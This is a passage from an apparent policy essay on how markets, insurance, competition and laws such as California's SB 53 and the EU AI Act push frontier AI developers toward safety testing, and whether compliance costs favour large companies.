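Markets already put some pressure on developers to test and disclose. Brookings expects safety reports and risk assessments to become normal requirements when companies buy AI systems, raise money or are acquired. A hospital choosing between two AI agents could rule out one whose developer would not share test results. Small customers have much less influence, and people who are not customers have almost none.

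Some venture capitalists told Brookings that even indirect compliance could raise costs for the companies they back, while others treat good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. Public ratings could give investors more information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that companies improve after a public assessment when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. However, a rating of a company's published policies cannot show whether the company follows them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes audits to check this, and customers and investors could then rely on the results.

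Insurers could in principle require tests before they cover a developer and charge more for weak containment. To set those prices, they need a record of past claims, which hardly exists for frontier AI, and only a handful of companies would buy the policies. Without prices that reflect risk, insurance could give developers less reason to prevent losses, as Vaaler describes, because the insurer would bear them.

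Competition can encourage testing, since developers can sell safety as a feature, but a developer that delays a release to finish its tests gives rivals time to take its customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the effectiveness of developers' safety frameworks is uncertain and that outside checks on compliance are limited. It adds that most frameworks lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

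Competition can lead a developer to abandon a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic's promise to pause shows. In 2023 the company committed to pausing training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangers, whatever other developers did. It withdrew this unilateral commitment in February 2026. There is a reasonable case for withdrawing it, since a developer that stops alone loses revenue and staff, and a less careful rival may build the same model a few months later. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, and the public gains little from a promise that a developer keeps only until it becomes a competitive disadvantage.

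The same company later disclosed the visa applications voluntarily. The disclosure caused it some embarrassment, but a pause could have made it fall behind the other leading developers. Voluntary action may therefore work fairly well for incident reports but badly for anything that delays a release.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its commitment, but it could not have prevented the change because it lets developers loosen their own frameworks. Only a duty that applies to every developer can remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing, and a state law cannot impose that duty on foreign developers that do no business in the state.

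### Do the costs protect large developers?

Opponents of regulation often argue that it protects the large companies it was meant to restrain, because small ones cannot afford to comply. The Future Society's figures give this some support. It estimates that compliance would cost 1.34% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations, about 19 times the share for a model trained with a hundred times as many, because many compliance costs are fixed.

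US state laws mostly spare smaller developers these costs through their $500 million revenue threshold. Brookings counted only five to eight companies under SB 53. Smaller frontier developers still have to write a few pages and report any incidents that occur. If anything, the threshold favors challengers over established companies.

Brookings reports a different worry, that companies might stay just below a threshold. This seems unlikely for the revenue threshold. If compliance cost a company $5 million a year, for example, that would be 1% of its revenue at the threshold, and few companies would stop growing to avoid that cost. Staying under 10^26 operations is easier, because a developer can plan the size of a training run and use better methods to make up for some of the lost compute.

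The objection is stronger in Europe, where the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system does, regardless of its maker's size. The German estimate of $600,000 is 30% of a year's revenue for a startup that brings in $2 million, and about 0.001% for a company that brings in $50 billion. European legislators have accepted part of the criticism. According to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), this summer's amendments ease the burden on small and medium-sized companies and on somewhat larger ones.

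Open-source projects may have no company behind them to do the paperwork. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that the proposed US reporting duty could burden these projects disproportionately because they do not fit traditional ownership models. The Commerce Department expected the rule to apply only to "well-resourced technology companies", since nobody else could afford the computing power. The department was probably right about the largest training runs, but ITIF's concern would become serious if lawmakers extended reporting to smaller models and agents.

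Exempting companies by revenue also weakens safety. A young company can spend $1 billion of its investors' money on a frontier model before it sells anything, and the state laws would not require it to have a safety framework or an audit. A company with that much to spend on training can afford the tests. Lawmakers could close this gap without affecting small businesses by applying the heavier duties to any company that exceeds either the revenue threshold or a high threshold for training spending.
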